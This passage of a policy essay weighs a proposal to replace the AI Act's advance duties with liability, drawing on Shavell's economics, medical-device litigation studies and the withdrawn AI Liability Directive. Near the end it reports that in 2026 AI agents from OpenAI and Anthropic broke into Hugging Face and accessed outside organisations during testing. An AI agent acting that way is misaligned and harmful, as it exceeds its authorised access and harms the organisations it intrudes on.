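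The directive doesn't let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person by contract, but it is less strict about contracts between firms. If two firms are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A manufacturer can agree to waive that right against a small software maker whose component it uses. The directive doesn't provide for a similar waiver for a large AI developer, and Kretschmer and colleagues would probably dislike one.

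In the paper, disclosing inputs can free a developer from liability. But under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. Complying with the order does not excuse a defect, and under the preamble, a firm cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must protect trade secrets, but they can require a firm to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

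Even after disclosure, an AI system may be too complex for a claimant to prove what went wrong. A court must then presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely, although the defendant can rebut the presumption. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. These rules partly solve the problem of proof that the paper leaves open, but only for harms the directive covers.

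The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An AI system launched earlier may still come under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new under the preamble, even if the modification results from the system's own continuous learning.

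## Liability after harm or rules in advance: argument, evidence and reception

The matrix assigns liability to particular firms, but it doesn't justify replacing most of the AI Act's advance duties with liability. Kretschmer and colleagues justify this by its effects on innovation. They argue that because legislators cannot foresee the uses of a general-purpose technology, many advance duties will be wrong and will deter investment. In their view, heavy burdens on developers will favour large firms and low-liability uses, whereas well-designed liability rules would reward better data and leave room for open-source work.

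The paper reasons from the incentives that firms would face and offers no new data or formal model, so the strength of its argument depends on each step of that reasoning.

The first step depends heavily on their claim that AI resembles electricity more than nuclear power. The two differ in how many uses they have and in how bad a single accident can be, but a technology could have as many uses as electricity and still be extremely dangerous in a few of them. The Verfassungsblog essay does not explain how legislators would recognise such a use before an accident.

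The essay's step about burdens on developers concerns how the law divides legal risk between developers and deployers. It is a warning about liability, so it gives no reason to prefer liability to advance duties. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, makes a similar complaint about American state laws. He argues that special penalties for using AI deter adoption and favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups and nonprofits, and he would rather apply the general law of harmful conduct. His objection also applies to the matrix, which is a liability regime specific to AI.

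### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations in choosing between liability after harm and rules in advance: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm they cause, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

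The paper's argument for liability is strongest where firms know more than regulators. A lender knows more than a regulator about its own records and what it would cost to improve them. If it expects to pay for bad decisions, it can choose the precautions that are worth their cost. But Shavell's test compares what the firm and the regulator know, so the argument is weaker for general-purpose models, whose developers can't list all the uses any more than a regulator can. Liability still has some advantage here, because a firm that expects to be liable for unknown risks has a reason to look for them.

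Liability also tends to cost less to run than advance approval, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while advance approval imposes costs on every firm it covers, including the harmless ones. The saving would be smaller for AI than for a product such as a ladder, because each AI lawsuit may need expensive technical experts.

Firms' limited ability to pay, however, favours rules set in advance. Suppose a start-up with €5 million in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing €500 million in damage, and could halve that risk for €100,000. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by €250,000, so it is worth taking. But the start-up can pay at most €5 million, so the precaution reduces its own expected payments by only €2,500. That gives it little financial reason to act. A duty to take the precaution before launch doesn't depend on the firm's wealth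 in this way. Compulsory insurance might also help, if insurers could price the risk.

This is a serious gap in a system built around liability, and the paper's exception for technologies like nuclear power fills only part of it. Even nuclear law combines rules in advance with liability. Operators need a licence before they start, and international conventions make them strictly liable for accidents.

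In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell models both systems as imperfect. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so its standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability gives firms too little incentive to take care because some escape lawsuits and others can't pay in full. Either system can therefore work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one alone. A minimum standard restrains firms that have little to fear from a lawsuit, and liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more than the minimum.

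Shavell's model therefore supports the Commission's view that safety rules and liability belong together. It also implies that a regulator who can count on liability has less need to set demanding standards for everybody. Kretschmer and colleagues could use this to argue for fewer advance duties, but not for replacing those duties with liability.

### Evidence from medical devices

The idea that liability steers work away from risky uses has some empirical support. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied American medical implants after a wave of lawsuits. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with these implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the companies that had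 supplied the silicone. Suppliers became worried about all implants, and a growing number stopped selling materials to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo examined all granted US medical device patents with application dates between 1985 and 1995. They used a text-analysis algorithm to find the technical categories with many implant patents, then compared these with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that had not caused the lawsuits.

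Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting in other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Implant patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. This is evidence against falling demand from frightened patients as the explanation. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

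The suppliers' own innovation did not fall noticeably, even at DuPont. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so they could leave that market with little financial loss, but the implant makers couldn't do without the materials. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

The developer of a foundation model is in a similar position to DuPont. It sells one input to many industries and might give up its medical customers without losing much revenue. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, especially if harms are hard to predict and many downstream firms are small enough to go bankrupt. This is a problem for the matrix, which makes developers liable for missing or outdated data even when the harm occurs in a customer's product.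 A developer could respond by collecting better medical data, as Kretschmer et al. hope, or by forbidding medical uses.

Liability doesn't always discourage innovation, however. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier large studies that found the opposite. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer equipment, which would give manufacturers less reason to invent it.

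Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, later looked at lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, matching major lawsuits with the firms' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new products. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was under way, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply in the affected product category. Its competitors in that category also became less likely to apply, though the drop was smaller.

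The damage didn't spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. Of these results, the improvement in safety comes closest to what Kretschmer and colleagues predict, that firms facing liability will invest in quality.

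But the same study shows that liability can depend heavily on regulation. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA collected some reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in an undisclosed database covering 100 product categories. Galasso and Luo found that the likelihood of litigation depended substantially on whether such reports were public. A duty to report AI incidents publicly might therefore make liability much more effective. Regulation can also displace liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that devices which had passed the FDA's strictest review were protected from many lawsuits under state law, and litigation over them dropped.

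The FDA regulated these devices throughout, so neither study can show whether liability should replace advance rules. Both measure the effect of adding liability to existing safety regulation. The paper proposes relying on liability with much less regulation, and the evidence from medical devices is of little use in judging that proposal.

### Harms that nobody sues over

Liability for AI looks weakest on Shavell's remaining condition, the chance that victims will sue. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds it unsurprising that American and European lawmakers turned to risk regulation, since the known risks of AI arguably strain the traditional liability model. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she explains that AI harms tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, and that their cause is often difficult to prove. Some are still only risks of future harm.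 For example, a person whose medical records a chatbot has memorised but not yet revealed may have nothing to sue over.

An AI tool used on many people can harm a large number of them without any one of them being able to prove that the tool made the difference. Suppose 100,000 older applicants would normally each have a 10% chance of an interview, and a biased hiring tool lowers it to 9%. The bias deprives 1,000 people of an interview. But 91,000 are rejected in all, and 90,000 of them would have been rejected anyway, so each can show only a 1.1% chance that the bias was the reason. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would dismiss every individual claim for a lost interview.

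Kretschmer and colleagues have a partial answer, because they define liability to include a duty to correct unlawful outcomes. A court could order the firm to fix the hiring tool without knowing which applicants had lost an interview. But somebody would still have to discover the pattern, and a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. A regulator or an advocacy group with access to the firm's records would be much better placed to find it. The duty also doesn't help with harms that are not clearly unlawful, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news.

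The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, raised related objections to the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, criticising it for neglecting systemic risks and immaterial harms. It also argued that claimants would struggle to obtain evidence about the most advanced general-purpose systems, which would severely undermine their cases if they had to prove fault. The paper's requirement that firms know and disclose their inputs would help claimants obtain some of this evidence, but a list of training data doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

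Kaminski also warns that risk regulation brings "policy baggage", problems already familiar from other fields. Her warning is compatible with the paper's criticisms of the AI Act, but her points about scale and causation make it hard to see liability as the main tool for harms like the one in the hiring example.

### A response in favour of strict liability

Published responses to the paper are hard to find. One is *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (2024), by the lawyer Noto La Diega and the computer scientist Bezerra. They cite the paper's criticism that the AI Act sets firms the impossible task of predicting how a system will affect fundamental rights, and that firms can get round it by shifting liability through contracts. They also agree with the paper's central claim that liability after the event can adapt to future developments in AI.

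Kretschmer and colleagues leave open the choice between strict and fault-based liability, but Noto La Diega and Bezerra argue for strict liability, mainly because fault presupposes some foresight. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, may do something nobody foresaw. In that case nobody may be at fault, and the victim gets nothing.

Kretschmer et al. thought the AI Liability Directive did little to solve this. It would have let courts presume that a firm's fault had caused the damage, but only if six conditions were met, by their count. A claimant who wanted evidence from a developer would have had to identify the specific high-risk system suspected of causing the harm. That is difficult when several companies have contributed to a product and the victim sees only the result.

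Noto La Diega and Bezerra dispute the criticism that strict liability would burden businesses with lawsuits. Europe has had strict liability for defective products for decades, they say, and has seen few disputes. They also quote the impact assessment in which the Commission expected the savings and extra revenue from clearer law to exceed the moderate cost of complying with strict liability for AI. For small firms, they suggest capping liability or subsidising insurance.

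The small number of disputes is weak evidence that strict liability is manageable for firms, because victims may have found defects too hard to prove. Caps on liability would worsen the problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. The start-up in the earlier example took too little care because it could lose no more than €5 million, and a cap would have the same effect on a firm with more money.

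Hacker objected that strict liability for the developer of a foundation model would be excessive, because the model might have a thousand applications of which only one is high-risk. Noto La Diega and Bezerra answer that the developer could still defend itself by proving *force majeure*, an event outside its control. This defence could undo much of their proposal. They want strict liability because agents behave unpredictably, but if unpredictable behaviour counts as *force majeure*, developers would escape liability in the cases meant to justify strict liability. A narrower defence, perhaps one limited to deliberate misuse by customers, would fit their argument better.

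### The withdrawn directive and the debate of October 2026

Noto La Diega and Bezerra wanted the EU to scrap the AI Liability Directive and start again. The Commission announced early in 2025 that it would drop the proposal, but it has so far not started on a replacement. Lawmakers immediately disagreed about whether to drop it. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the German conservative Axel Voss warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability. Supporters of the directive blamed pressure from the technology industry. In the Parliament's internal market committee, however, three political groups, including Voss's own, sided with the Commission.

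The Commission formally withdrew the proposed directive on 6 October 2025. It considered agreement among governments unlikely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Digital Policy Alert also reports that the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided on 3 December not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

When the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, victims lost help in obtaining evidence and proving causation, which is less than the directive's name suggests. National law on fault still applies. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out that the directive contained no substantive rules on what counts as fault when AI causes harm. If a hospital uses an opaque diagnostic system that makes a mistake, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault, and the directive would not have resolved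 this.

AI agents raised the issue again in 2026. That summer, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October the Commission was looking into reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had accessed outside organisations during testing (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

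These incidents don't fit the available liability rules well. The matrix classifies systems by how firms deploy them, so it has no obvious place for a system that its developer is still testing. As the only firm involved, the developer would presumably be liable, but the paper's division of responsibility doesn't help establish that. The revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help much either, since it doesn't cover damage to property used only for work. A company hacked by an agent would mostly have to rely on national law.

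On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated global AI governance, and much of the debate was about liability within the EU. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" among national governments. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued in an interview shortly before the debate that these laws were not enough, because a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone.

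Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development as well as finished products, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook and that its critics were living on a different planet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

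There is no sign that Kretschmer and colleagues influenced the withdrawal or the debate. The Commission dropped the directive for lack of agreement, and the calls to revive it followed break-ins by AI agents three years after the paper appeared. The politicians also divided along different lines from the paper. Those who wanted liability rules generally wanted strong advance safeguards too. Voss, for instance, proposed international inspections with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, incident reports and liability requirements, which is close to the combination that Shavell's model supports. Kokalari, who wanted less regulation, cited the AI Act as a reason not to add liability. None of the speakers quoted by Soares or Stanciuc proposed replacing the Act's advance duties with liability.
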